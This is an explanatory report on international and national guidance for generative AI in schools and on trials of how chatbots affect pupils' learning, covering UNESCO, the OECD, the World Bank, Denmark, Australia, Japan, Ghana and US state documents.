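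Starting with teachers determines what a ministry buys, but it does not delay use by pupils who have phones. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education in 2025. The World Bank's order therefore makes most sense in the countries it was written for, where few pupils have a device or a connection. In richer systems, a teacher-first policy needs a separate rule on what pupils may do with tools the school did not supply.

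### What governments should ask of suppliers

In 2023 UNESCO wrote that providers of generative AI should be responsible for "upholding ethical practices" and for preventing the spread of disinformation and hate speech, according to TRT World's *UNESCO seeks regulation for GenAI use in education to protect data privacy* (2023). A government could write the requests in the 2026 statement into a contract. An official can check whether a supplier allows an audit or hands over data in a usable format much more easily than whether it upholds ethical practices.

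The OECD asks governments to set clear expectations for privacy, safety, testing for bias, transparency and fit with educational goals. Companies did not design general-purpose tools for learning, so the OECD also wants education systems to give developers incentives to build educational tools. It wants those systems to support research on whether the tools work.

The Council makes the same distinction between general-purpose and educational tools. It also aims to reduce dependence on AI developed outside Europe, an aim missing from the UNESCO and World Bank recommendations. This is partly industrial policy. A European chatbot might be easier to hold to European law, but its origin has no bearing on how well it teaches. A ministry that follows the advice may have to choose between a European product and a better one from elsewhere.

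The World Bank's advice is the most commercial. It suggests contracts that pay for results or use, so that a ministry does not commit to technology that soon becomes outdated. It also recommends keeping the AI model separate from the application that teachers see, so that a ministry could switch to a cheaper or better model without retraining users. For schools with poor internet connections, it favours tools that work offline and small models that cost less to run.

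The Bank's recommendation of pay-as-you-go contracts is in some tension with its warning about volatile bills. Under these contracts, a ministry avoids buying licences that nobody uses, but its bill rises if the tool proves popular. A spending cap would limit the bill, but it could also cut teachers off in the middle of a term.

A large supplier can refuse to open its system to auditors from a small country with only a few hundred schools. Several governments making the same demand together would have more leverage. Tonga's education minister, Moale Otunuku, made a related point at the 2026 Global Smart Education Conference, arguing that fairness in education requires common regional standards as well as strong infrastructure. The ministerial statement could be the basis for joint demands if its 23 countries put the same conditions in their contracts.

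### How the tone changed between 2023 and 2026

The 2023 advice reads as a response to an emergency. UNESCO's then director-general, Audrey Azoulay, called generative AI a "tremendous opportunity" that could also cause "harm and prejudice", and said it could not enter education without public engagement and government safeguards. UNESCO addressed governments as lawmakers who had fallen behind the technology. It mostly stressed dangers that any internet user faces, such as loss of privacy and disinformation.

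By 2026 the international bodies were addressing governments more as buyers and managers. The World Bank was advising on budgets, and ministers at UNESCO were discussing exit costs. The main worry about pupils had also changed. The OECD, the Council and the Commission all warn that pupils may rely on AI for the work that builds their skills. In 2023 people, including those behind New York's first ban, could only suspect this, but by 2026 the OECD and the Commission could cite experiments.

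The newer advice is stricter in some respects and looser in others. The OECD's first stage includes no generative AI, which is more restrictive than anything in UNESCO's seven steps, while the Council urges governments to help teachers build AI into their lessons. The 2026 texts all treat generative AI as already present in schools, so they focus less on whether to allow it and more on the conditions for its use.

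The change also comes partly from who wrote each document. UNESCO wrote its 2023 guidance for governments, while ministers and their delegates adopted the 2026 statement. Ministers have to pay for what they adopt, which helps explain why they considered exchange rates.

### Does the advice make a difference?

Critics say that the advice is vague, that nobody enforces it, and that poor countries cannot follow it. The four questions of pupils, tools, place and task offer an easy test of vagueness. UNESCO's 2023 guidance addresses pupils by giving an age of 13. The OECD's order addresses tools but gives no ages. The Council's conclusions address none of the four. They ask member states to promote AI literacy in teacher training "where applicable" and to let teachers bring AI tools into their lessons "when relevant", so a government could do very little and still claim to have complied.

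*Governing AI in Education*, by Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues, compared instruments from UNESCO, the OECD, UNICEF, the Council of Europe, the EU, the World Bank and standards bodies, all published or updated between 2018 and September 2025. It found broad agreement on human-centred aims, transparency, accountability and the protection of children's data. It also found that the instruments lacked education-specific indicators that a ministry could measure and report to show whether its schools were following the advice. The priorities that ministers adopted in 2026 do not include any either.

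The recommendations are vague partly because member states have to agree on them. *Artificial intelligence as a site of global educational governance* (Scapin, 2026) summarises an academic article that finds tensions in UNESCO's role between human rights principles, the priorities of member states and the influence of large technology companies. Some countries would not sign a text that named specific tasks and tools. Such a text would also date quickly, and it would suit some school systems badly because countries divide up decisions about schools differently.

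The critics are right about enforcement. Of the instruments that Chumachenko and colleagues compared, only the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights are binding, and both cover far more than schools. Ministers who signed the 2026 statement would face no penalty for buying a system without estimating its cost.

The complaint about poor countries matters most in practice. Malawi's education minister, Bright Msaka, told the same conference as Otunuku that unstable internet, power shortages, too few devices and untrained teachers stop advanced AI platforms from being useful. 李 and 乔 report that Senegal's minister for employment and vocational training said only 5% of the country's institutions had an adequate internet connection. Chumachenko and colleagues also found too little help with implementation for places like these.

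Some of the recommendations are harder to carry out than others. Auditing a commercial AI system takes specialists whom even rich ministries struggle to hire. Working out the full cost of a purchase takes a few competent officials and a supplier willing to quote prices. Poor countries gain the most from doing this because they can least afford a mistake. The OECD's first stage, learning without generative AI, costs nothing extra.

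Defenders of the international bodies reply that their advice has an effect even though it isn't binding, because ministries copy it. Guidance has certainly spread since early 2024, when only half of the governments in the OECD's comparison had any. By 2026, nearly two-thirds of European education systems addressed AI through a national strategy, guidance or policy framework, according to the European Commission, which cites a study by Eurydice, a network that compares 38 of those systems. Individual cases also fit the argument, such as Tonga, which is redesigning its national framework for teacher training to make AI literacy a core skill, much as UNESCO would want.

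This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Ministries were all facing the same software at the same time, and would probably have written about data protection and teacher training without guidance from UNESCO or the OECD. A national age limit of 13 could come from UNESCO or equally from OpenAI's terms of service. Influence also runs the other way, since ministers who agree on a text at UNESCO or in the Council can include what they have already decided at home. To show copying, a researcher would have to trace particular wording from an international document into later national ones.

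So far, governments have also tended to adopt the easier recommendations. Eurydice found that most European education systems help schools write plans for digital education, but that only a minority systematically include it when they check school quality. Without those checks, a ministry will rarely have grounds for withdrawing a tool.

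## National guidance: what it says and how far it binds

Guidance has no legal force, unlike a statute or a curriculum order, so a head teacher who disagrees with it may do something else. Governments often put law and advice in the same booklet, which makes the difference easy to miss.

Denmark's education ministry (Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet) published *Anbefalinger om brug af generativ AI i undervisningen i folkeskolen* in June 2025. It covers public primary and lower secondary schools. One chapter sets out the binding rules. By statute, each school's board approves its teaching materials, and an order on examinations forbids pupils to use generative AI in written and oral exams. The next chapter contains seven recommendations. Most are optional, but the second, to use products that comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is a legal duty even though it is listed as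 a recommendation.

### How advice comes to bind

Legal scholars call advice "soft law" when people treat it as binding even though nobody can enforce it. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations often practise anticipatory compliance, changing their behaviour before a rule binds them because they expect enforcement later.

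A ministry's advice can become a binding rule inside a school. Suppose a ministry advises schools to keep pupils' names out of chatbots. A head teacher knows that if something goes wrong, a parent or the data-protection authority will ask whether the school followed the advice. Following it takes little effort, and the head would have to justify doing anything else. So the head copies the advice into the school's own rules, which pupils must then follow.

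Governments sometimes make guidance binding. The US Justice Department made the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, standards for making websites usable by disabled people, part of its rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act. In Australia, national guidance advises "appropriate care" when entering information into AI tools, while Victoria has a stricter rule against entering any personal information.

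The research behind this account is mostly about federal agencies, the industries they oversee and hiring at public universities, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in schools. Advice also has no effect on teachers who never receive it, and in a 2026 Gallup survey that Memon and colleagues cite, only 18% of American educators had received formal guidance on AI from their school's administrators.

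### The commonest response

Guidance was already common by early 2024, but its content varied a good deal among the 18 governments that Vidal and colleagues compared:

- In seven, guidance discouraged use below a certain age.
- In four, it recommended that schools use only approved tools.
- In five (Austria, Czechia, France, Korea and the Flemish Community of Belgium), it explicitly encouraged students to use generative AI.
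- In two, it allowed generative AI for homework. Seven more governments reported that homework use was allowed in practice, without guidance on the point.

A year later, the situation in Europe was similar. The country annex to the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a 2025 survey by European Schoolnet, a network of education ministries. Of the 23 countries that responded, ten covered generative AI in an existing or planned strategy, and nine more were developing or planning guidance or policies. Countries that restricted generative AI usually restricted a particular tool or setting, such as assessment, or relied on rules about devices.

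Governments can issue guidance quickly because no parliament has to vote on it. Guidance also suits countries where the national government cannot give schools orders. Danish law leaves the choice of teaching materials to school boards, and Australian states run their own schools. A government that starts with guidance can still impose restrictions later. Norway already had national guidelines when it announced its near-ban for younger pupils in June 2026.

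### Five national texts

The Australian Department of Education's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2023) was written by a taskforce from every state and territory, the non-government school sectors and the national education agencies. It has six principles, on teaching, wellbeing, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy, divided into 25 short statements. The taskforce called the Framework "aspirational", and many of the statements describe a good outcome without specifying who must bring it about. For example, the statement that "generative AI tools are tested before they are used" does not specify whether the school, the state or the supplier does the testing.

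In *AI framework for schools released*, federal education minister Clare made the Framework sound firmer, writing that it made clear schools "should only" use the tools in ways that respect privacy and comply with Australian law. Part of this is binding, but only because schools already had to follow the law.

Ministers promised to review the Framework within 12 months and annually after that. They endorsed the first review in June 2025, about 20 months after publishing the Framework. According to the Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, the taskforce, which was reviewing its own work, was satisfied with the Framework and credited it with predicting emerging risks such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people). None of the Framework's 25 statements mentions deepfakes, although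 several, such as the one on wellbeing and safety, are broad enough to cover them. The more practical changes were outside the Framework, in optional curriculum material about AI and a project to set national expectations for AI products.

Japan's education ministry called its 2023 guidelines temporary. They aim to let schools begin cautiously and evaluate the results, to strengthen fact-checking and information literacy, and to encourage teachers to use AI to reduce their own workload. The ministry warned schools against putting personal information into prompts. It also gave unusually concrete advice on homework. It said teachers should tell pupils not to use AI for graded work, and should check whether an assignment draws on the pupil's own experience and whether the pupil understood the content.

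France's 2025 framework attaches conditions on data protection, transparency and pedagogical responsibility to the uses that it permits, according to the OECD's summary.

The Danish recommendations are more cautious in tone than the Australian principles. The ministry bases them on a precautionary principle, because generative AI can either help or prevent teaching from achieving its purpose and because little is known about the long-term effects. Eurydice's *Denmark* (2025) lists the seven in English, and in short they are:

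1. Agree on a common framework for the school.
2. Use products that comply with the GDPR.
3. Help staff to discuss what the technology can and cannot do.
4. Develop teachers' knowledge and skills.
5. Use generative AI only when it serves an educational purpose.
6. Talk with pupils about when and how they may use it in each subject.
7. Tell parents about the school's approach.

Five of the seven recommendations are about conversations and decisions among adults in the school. The ministry states that Denmark has no national guidelines on how schools may use generative AI in lessons, so the recommendations help a school write its own rules but are not themselves the rules. To make them more concrete, the ministry added three sample exercises, in Danish, English and science.

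Ghana's text is instead a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2035 from the ministry responsible for communication and digital technology. President John Mahama launched it in April 2026. Education is the first of its eight pillars, and the largest target is to train more than a million "AI-ready" young people by 2033, starting in the first year of high school. The ministry wants primary pupils to learn the basics of coding and data science, and secondary pupils to learn practical AI skills and data ethics.

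Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026) analysed the strategy as an education policy in *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI* and found it much stronger on labour-market skills than on classroom practice. The ministry encourages students to use existing AI to improve their productivity, but the strategy has no guidance on how students should disclose that use or how teachers should grade the result. Teachers appear mainly as people to train. The ministry plans to collect data in Ghanaian languages for building AI systems, but does not say how AI could help a teacher explain a concept in Twi or Ewe.

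Some of this criticism judges an economic strategy as if it were a school handbook, and the researchers say that several of them have a professional stake in AI and education in Ghana. But their main point still holds. If the programme works, a million young people will be using AI for schoolwork, and their teachers will need guidance on homework that the strategy doesn't contain. Ghana is not unusual in this. Nyaaba and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 24 national AI strategies, which found that many emphasised training people to work in AI and gave far less attention to AI in teaching.

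### May a 14-year-old plan an essay with a chatbot?

To see the differences, suppose a 14-year-old asks to use a chatbot to plan an essay and the teacher checks national guidance for an answer.

Australia's Framework sets no age limit and does not list permitted tasks. Under statement 1.5, the work that teachers set should make clear how pupils should or should not use generative AI, and should still allow a fair evaluation of the pupil's ability. Under statement 1.6, schools help pupils to use the tools ethically, including by giving proper attribution. So the teacher decides whether pupils may use a chatbot, and should state the decision in the assignment. If a pupil is allowed to use one, the pupil should acknowledge it. The Framework does not address the harder question of whether a plan written by a chatbot takes away the thinking that the essay was supposed to practise. Statement 1.4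 says only that AI should support critical thinking and not restrict it.

In Denmark, the teacher has more to check. The school board has the legal power to approve teaching materials, and the municipality must ensure that the school's use complies with the GDPR. An outside product usually needs a data-processing agreement. If the school has an approved tool and its framework allows this kind of use, the teacher only has to check whether the use serves an educational purpose in the subject.

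The sample exercise for Danish lessons is for grades 6 to 9, which include most 14-year-olds. Pupils give a chatbot increasingly detailed information about who is writing a text, for whom and why. They then examine the model texts it produces and work through several drafts of the same text. A teacher could reasonably conclude that a chatbot may help with planning if the pupil has to judge and revise what it offers. However, pupils may not use generative AI in an exam or in any preparation time before it, for instance to answer questions set by the teacher if those answers count towards the assessment.

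Neither country gives the teacher a plain yes or no. The Danish text is still more useful because it separates what the law settles from what calls for judgement, and describes one lesson in which using a chatbot makes sense. Japan's guidelines come closest to a direct answer: no for a graded essay, and yes for an ungraded one if the sources are checked and the chatbot is acknowledged.

### Guidance in 35 American states and Puerto Rico

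American schools get most of their official advice from the states. Oregon published the first state guidance in August 2023, and 35 states and Puerto Rico had published guidance by the end of August 2026. In November 2026, Memon and colleagues at the University of Washington published an analysis of all 36 documents, which total 1,539 pages and range from two pages (Hawaii) to 408 (Illinois).

Two researchers independently answered the same 30 questions about every document, such as whether it covered deepfakes or committed the state to regular reviews. They agreed on 86.3% of the 1,080 answers and settled the rest by discussion. They then had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, answer the questions as a check. It disagreed with them on 145 answers, and on looking again they accepted its version in 60 cases. These are the main results:

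| Topic or feature | Share of the 36 documents |
| --- | --- |
| Academic integrity, data privacy, algorithmic bias | 97% each |
| Professional development for teachers | 92% |
| Preparation for work, personalised learning, equal access | 86% each |
| Evaluating suppliers | 83% |
| A plan, timeline or roadmap | 56% |
| Deepfakes | 50% |
| Funding | 47% |
| A commitment to a review cycle | 47% |
| Rural or underserved districts | 42% |
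| AI companions | 22% |
| Tribal or Indigenous communities | 14% |

New Jersey's three-page document is the only one with nothing on privacy or academic integrity. Privacy is easy for states to address because federal law already covers much of it. FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of student records, is the most cited source, appearing in 29 of the documents. Newer problems get less attention. Only eight states discuss AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and they do so mostly in documents issued or updated in 2026. Five of those states have no law on the subject.

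The percentages can make the guidance look more thorough than it is, because a document counts as covering a topic whether it gives it a sentence or a chapter. Delaware's guidance counts as covering deepfakes because of one sentence about manipulating media to impersonate people. Although 92% of the documents cover professional development, Memon and colleagues found that they generally recommend training without specifying its format, its topics or how it would fit into teachers' schedules. They also found that the documents support personalised learning, a common argument for bringing AI into classrooms, without giving examples of software that achieves it.

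The researchers also tested whether states' guidance reflected the needs of their own pupils. For instance, they compared the rural share of the population in states that mention rural schools with the share in states that do not. They found no significant relationship between what states wrote and their rural population, numbers of English learners or pupils with disabilities, school spending, broadband access or party control of the legislature. The exception was that states with more Native American pupils were more likely to mention tribal communities.

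The null results are limited evidence because there are only 36 documents and some of the comparisons are very lopsided. For example, only three documents omit professional development, so a test of whether richer states are more likely to include it had almost no chance of finding a difference. Any tailoring to local needs was too weak to show up in these tests.

### TeachAI and the copying of official texts

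To trace where the content of the states' documents came from, Memon and colleagues collected every web link in them and searched the text for the names of organisations, laws and other states. They found 5,351 references to 328 different sources.

Two-thirds of the sources appear in only one document, and the few that states share are mostly federal laws, federal agencies and a small group of nonprofits. The nonprofit that appears most often is TeachAI, which publishes a toolkit of model guidance for schools. It is in 28 of the 36 documents, as many as the US Department of Education. Code.org, which promotes computer science in schools and helped to launch TeachAI, appears in 16, as does Digital Promise, another nonprofit. The three wrote the toolkit together, so they are not fully independent sources.

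A citation is weak evidence of influence, since a state may include TeachAI in a list of useful links and take nothing from it. Copied text is better evidence. Wyoming's guidance uses TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Across all the documents, the researchers counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases, but these overlap, so a single copied sentence of 30 words would produce 21 of them. Using a stricter measure, they found 88 nearly identical sentences.

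States also cite each other, though less than one might expect. Most of the 61 such citations are to a few early publishers, such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. States said they had adopted something from another state in only eight of the 61. The study discloses that its first author helped write Washington's guidance.

Citations give a partial answer to whether UNESCO and the OECD shape national policy in the United States. International organisations account for 58 of the 898 pairings of a document with a source it cites, while advocacy groups, nonprofits and unions account for 224.

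There are good reasons to copy. A state education department may have very few people with AI expertise, and TeachAI wrote its toolkit for reuse. An adequate text now may serve schools better than an original one in two years. The drawback is that any gap in the template is repeated in several states. Voters also have no say over TeachAI, whose partner Code.org receives funding from large technology companies. Many documents urgently insist that pupils must prepare for an "AI-driven" future. Memon and colleagues suspect that this tone comes less from direct corporate pressure than from states relying on outside groups to do the thinking. Either way, influencing the template would be an efficient way for a company to influence what 36 education departments publish.

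Most of the people credited with writing the guidance came from inside the school system. The 22 documents with credits name 565 people. Of those with a stated employer, 43% worked for districts or schools, 28% for the state education department, and only 8% for nonprofits. Students took part in five states. No document names a parent as a contributor, although 83% of them mention families as stakeholders or offer them advice. The other 14 documents name nobody, so some parents may have helped without credit.

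Education systems can give parents and students a say in AI rules. Australia's taskforce consulted parent bodies, students and unions, and in Czechia schools agree their own AI rules with boards that include parents and pupils. In *New AI framework for schools can be further improved*, the IEU, an Australian teachers' union, welcomed the Framework as a starting point but wanted more on consultation, teachers' workload and the commercial encroachment of AI in schools. The taskforce later included workload and market power among its six areas of work.

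### Vagueness or discretion

The usual complaint about this guidance is that it is too vague to use. Furze (2025) wrote in *What the National AI Plan Means for Schools* that the policies behind Australia's plan, including the 2023 Framework, "haven’t really been fleshed out". Much of the American guidance has the same problem. It seldom specifies who must check a product before pupils use it, decide what the school can afford, and stop using the product if it fails. Even Oklahoma, which gives "District Technology Teams" the job of developing district policy, does not specify which members are accountable.

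The argument for letting schools decide is that teachers, unlike ministries, know whether a class can already structure an argument. A detailed national rule would also go out of date as quickly as a detailed international one, and could overburden stretched districts. There is also a legal reason in Denmark, where a ministry that prescribed particular tools would be taking over a power that parliament gave to school boards.

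This defence is persuasive for teaching, because whether a student may use a chatbot to plan an essay depends on what the essay is for, and a single national answer would be wrong in many classrooms. It is much less persuasive for administration. Nobody gains when hundreds of districts each work out what a data-processing agreement should contain, and a small district is likely to do it badly or not at all.

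Those who argue that detail dates quickly also assume that somebody will keep the guidance up to date. The main advantage of guidance over law is that governments can revise it far more easily, so they ought to be more willing to include detail. They lose that advantage if they keep the text vague and never revise it. Yet fewer than half of the American documents commit the state to a review cycle, and 72% have no version history, so a teacher often cannot tell whether the advice predates the product.

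Some states give specific guidance but leave decisions to schools. Ohio offers a model policy that a district can adopt or change. Montana, Michigan and North Carolina supply rubrics for judging products. Rhode Island advises schools to write a maximum price into contracts, because the cost of AI models keeps changing. Alabama's template has a blank where the district fills in who is responsible for each risk. Denmark likewise offers sample lessons that teachers can use, alter or ignore.

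Another reason to settle more at school level, according to the Danish ministry, is that individual teachers should not have to face large questions of principle alone. The ministry takes this position even though the Danish government believes in leaving a lot to professional judgement. Teachers with no school policy have discretion but little to guide them in using it. If two teachers at the same school give a 14-year-old different answers, the pupil will probably conclude that there is no rule.

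## What experiments show about learning with generative AI

Danish and Australian guidance leaves teachers to judge whether a chatbot would do the thinking that students are supposed to practise by writing an essay. Researchers have begun to test this directly. In a review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University counted 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in their March edition. The results conflict, partly because the studies compare AI with very different alternatives.

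### Better work and better learning

A performance gain is better work produced while the AI is available, whereas a learning gain is better results on a later test taken without it. If two similar classes practise the same 20 equations, one of them with a chatbot, and both take a 20-question test a week later without help, comparing their test scores shows whether the chatbot produced a learning gain.

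| | Correct in practice | Correct on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class without a chatbot | 10 | 12 |
| Class with a chatbot | 16 | 10 |

During practice, the class with the chatbot gets six more questions right than the class that practised alone, a performance gain of 60%. On the test it gets two fewer right, a learning loss of about 17%. Because this loss is relative to the other class, pupils who used the chatbot may still know more than they did before the lesson. A teacher who marked only the practice would conclude that the chatbot had worked.

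The distinction between performance and learning is older than AI. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well, and later cannot remember or apply the material.

Most researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On a test with an SD of 10 marks, a gain of 0.2 SD is two marks. That gain is twice the median effect of 0.10 SD in a review of school trials in low- and middle-income countries.

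### How a chatbot could reduce learning

A pupil who works through a problem alone has to recall a method, try it, notice mistakes and try again. This effort helps the pupil remember the method, and copying a chatbot's answer skips it. Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool "cognitive offloading". It does little harm when a physics student uses a calculator for long division, but a great deal when pupils hand over the skill that the task is meant to practise.

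The same chatbot can also explain a point the pupil would otherwise have missed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) describe both effects with a simple model of a student who divides effort between research and writing. In the model, using AI as a tutor makes each minute of research more productive, but when AI writes the essay, its quality no longer depends on the student's own work, so the student puts less effort into both research and writing. Whether students learn more or less on average depends on which effect is larger.

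A study by Rismanchian and colleagues, included in Walker and colleagues' review, found signs of offloading in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform. Students can paste ALEKS word problems into a chatbot in seconds, but graph problems require them to manipulate a figure on the screen. After ChatGPT came out, older students working unsupervised spent less time on word problems than on graph problems. On supervised questions, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take a student from 80% correct to about 75%.

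Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, so something else could explain the result. But any other explanation, such as disruption from the pandemic, would have to affect word problems much more than graph problems. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education policy think tank, that the same thing might be happening in writing and science.

### A plain chatbot and one that gives hints

The best-known school experiment took place in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool, so that the groups are alike at the start. The journal PNAS published the results in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students attended four 90-minute sessions over a semester, and the researchers compared three ways of practising:

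- One group used a plain chatbot, much like ChatGPT, that would give the answer.
- A second used a tutoring version with hints designed by teachers, which would not give the answer directly.
- A third practised without AI.

Students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the group without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the group without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. These percentages are relative to the score of the group without AI.

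This result supports requiring hints in AI tools for mathematics practice, because the hints removed most or all of the harm. It does not show that pupils learn more with an AI tutor than without one, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a 127% improvement even if its product did not increase learning.

The trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and covered only four sessions. It may also have made copying unusually easy. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, point out that the trial's researchers had loaded the exercises into the system in advance, whereas students using ordinary chatbots take time to learn how to enter their homework into them.

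Later trials make it less clear that withholding answers is what matters. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, a newer model. Students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Fütterer and colleagues found that 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 learned about as much from standard ChatGPT as from versions with added prompts about motivation or study strategies.

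Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than the type of tool. The Turkish hints came from teachers who knew the exercises, while the other two designs used AI-generated guidance or general advice about studying. The students also differed, and an adult who signed up for a study may read an explanation that a 15-year-old would skip. A ministry would therefore have more reason to ask suppliers for results from a test taken without AI than to require every product to hide its answers.

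### Supervised tutoring in schools

The World Bank's trial in Nigeria found a much larger benefit with a free general-purpose chatbot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. First-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied opening prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, and walked around the room to keep students on task.

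In a paper test afterwards, the pupils who had won places scored 0.31 SD higher than the other group overall and 0.24 SD higher in English. They were also 0.21 SD ahead in the school's regular end-of-term exam, which covered more than the programme had taught. This is good evidence of a learning gain, because pupils had no chatbot in either exam.

The study is weaker evidence about AI because the comparison group had no extra sessions. Pupils in the programme could get up to 18 additional hours of supervised English, and some of the gain would probably have appeared with the same teachers using textbooks. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the researchers would have needed a third group with after-school lessons but no AI.

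Many pupils also missed the final test. Only 759 of the 1,328 pupils in the lottery took it, including 64% of those offered places and 50% of the rest. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this imbalance in several ways and still found a positive effect. But when they left out one large school, the overall effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and became statistically uncertain. A World Bank check of the code and data, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (San Martin and Sajid, December 2025), reproduced every table and chart. That rules out mistakes in running the calculations, but it doesn't make up for the missing comparison group.

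The researchers also projected gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD over a full school year, assuming that each extra day would help as much as the days in the pilot. Six weeks of data cannot support this projection, and few programmes of any kind produce gains that large. The trial does support funding supervised sessions where pupils would otherwise get no extra help, but not letting them use Copilot alone at home.

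Four other school trials in the review by Walker and colleagues used different comparisons:

| Country and pupils | What one group had | What the other group had | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone, 1,423 in grades 7–8 | Google's Gemini in half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks | Standard lessons | Gain of 0.258 SD |
| United States, 6,997 in grades 6–8 | A mathematics platform with an AI tutor | The same platform without it | No overall gain on a delayed test |
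| Taiwan, 770 in high school | A GPT-4o tutor, with exercises ordered to suit each student | The same tutor, with exercises in a fixed order | Gain of 0.15 SD |
| England, 344 aged 14–15 | A GPT-3.5 chatbot for studying texts | Note-taking, with or without the chatbot | Chatbot-only group understood and remembered less |

The trial in Sierra Leone provides the strongest evidence for supervised use by pupils. It used AI during ordinary lessons, so extra teaching time is less likely to explain the results than in Nigeria. Pupils worked in pairs towards objectives set by the teacher, and the class discussed the work. But Google helped run the trial of its own product, so an independent team should repeat it.

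The American trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues is the largest of the four, and its results are the most sobering. The AI tutor's hints and explanations slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions. Pupils did better on one practised item, but only if the platform required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. A school that already has a decent practice platform would have little reason to pay for the AI tutor.

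The trial in Taiwan tested a system that used signals from students' behaviour to choose their next Python programming exercise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the gain came without extra teaching time. Both groups had an AI tutor, so the trial measures the benefit of choosing exercises well and cannot show whether AI is better than no AI. Choosing exercises this way may be a better use of AI than making the chatbot produce more text.

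The English trial used GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four models, so a newer chatbot might explain the texts better. The pupils preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, but they learned least when they used only the chatbot, so pupil satisfaction is a poor basis for a school's decision to renew a licence.

### University students who chose how to use it

Contractor and Reyes tested the kind of chatbot that students use in practice. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay. Some could use any generative AI tool, including a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, and the rest could use only traditional resources. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so.

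On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the group that had been given chatbot access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher. A week later, it was still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead. Unrestricted access to a general-purpose chatbot therefore improved learning, which contradicts the simplest reading of the Turkish result.

Results varied with how students used the tool. Of the AI users, 61% mainly asked for explanations and 9% mainly had the chatbot write the essay, while most of the others did both. The 9% submitted better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage a week later, when they wrote without help. This fits the idea that students learn from a chatbot's explanations but not from having it write for them. The evidence is weak, though. If about half the students had access, the 9% were only six or seven people, and they had chosen how to use the tool.

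The time limit may matter more. Students who let ChatGPT write a paragraph could not leave early, and on average those with access spent more of their time reading and searching. Barcaui (2025), also in the Stanford review, asked 85 Brazilian undergraduates to prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it spent 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. So the same software may help in a supervised lesson of fixed length and do harm when students can stop as soon as the work looks finished, as they can with homework.

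This supports schools controlling the task and the time as well as the tool. It is less useful for setting age limits, because undergraduates are adults who already read and write well.

### Tools for teachers and tutors

Teacher-only use avoids the risk that pupils will let AI do their practice for them, and governments often choose it as the safer option. Many claims that AI saves teachers time rest on a trial in England, in which Roy and colleagues (2024) studied 259 Year 7 and 8 science teachers in 68 schools. For ten weeks, one group prepared lessons with ChatGPT and a guide to using it, while the other worked without AI. Walker and colleagues report that the first group saved 25 minutes a week, a cut of 31%, with no detected loss in the quality of lesson plans.

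The 31% cut in preparation time saved 25 minutes, which implies that preparation took about 80 minutes to begin with, a small part of a teacher's week. The trial measured time and lesson quality, so it does not show whether pupils learned more. It supports letting teachers use AI for planning, as a modest help with workload. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since the trial, so the saving could now be larger.

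Tutor CoPilot gives human tutors suggestions while they teach, and pupils never use the AI. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it for two months with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from American schools with many low-income families. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, according to a summary by De Simone and colleagues. Walker and colleagues give a range of 4 to 14 points, with the largest benefits for pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Because the trial includes a result for pupils, it supports teacher-only use better than studies without one.

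A trial published in 2026 shows that such tools can also backfire. Sungu and colleagues gave secondary teachers in Türkiye a GPT-4o chatbot for planning, marking and other work. They followed 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils for a semester, comparing pupils whose teachers had the chatbot with pupils whose teachers worked as usual. Average exam scores did not change, but pupils' motivation and confidence fell, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Scores did fall among pupils whose teachers' classes had been performing below the median.

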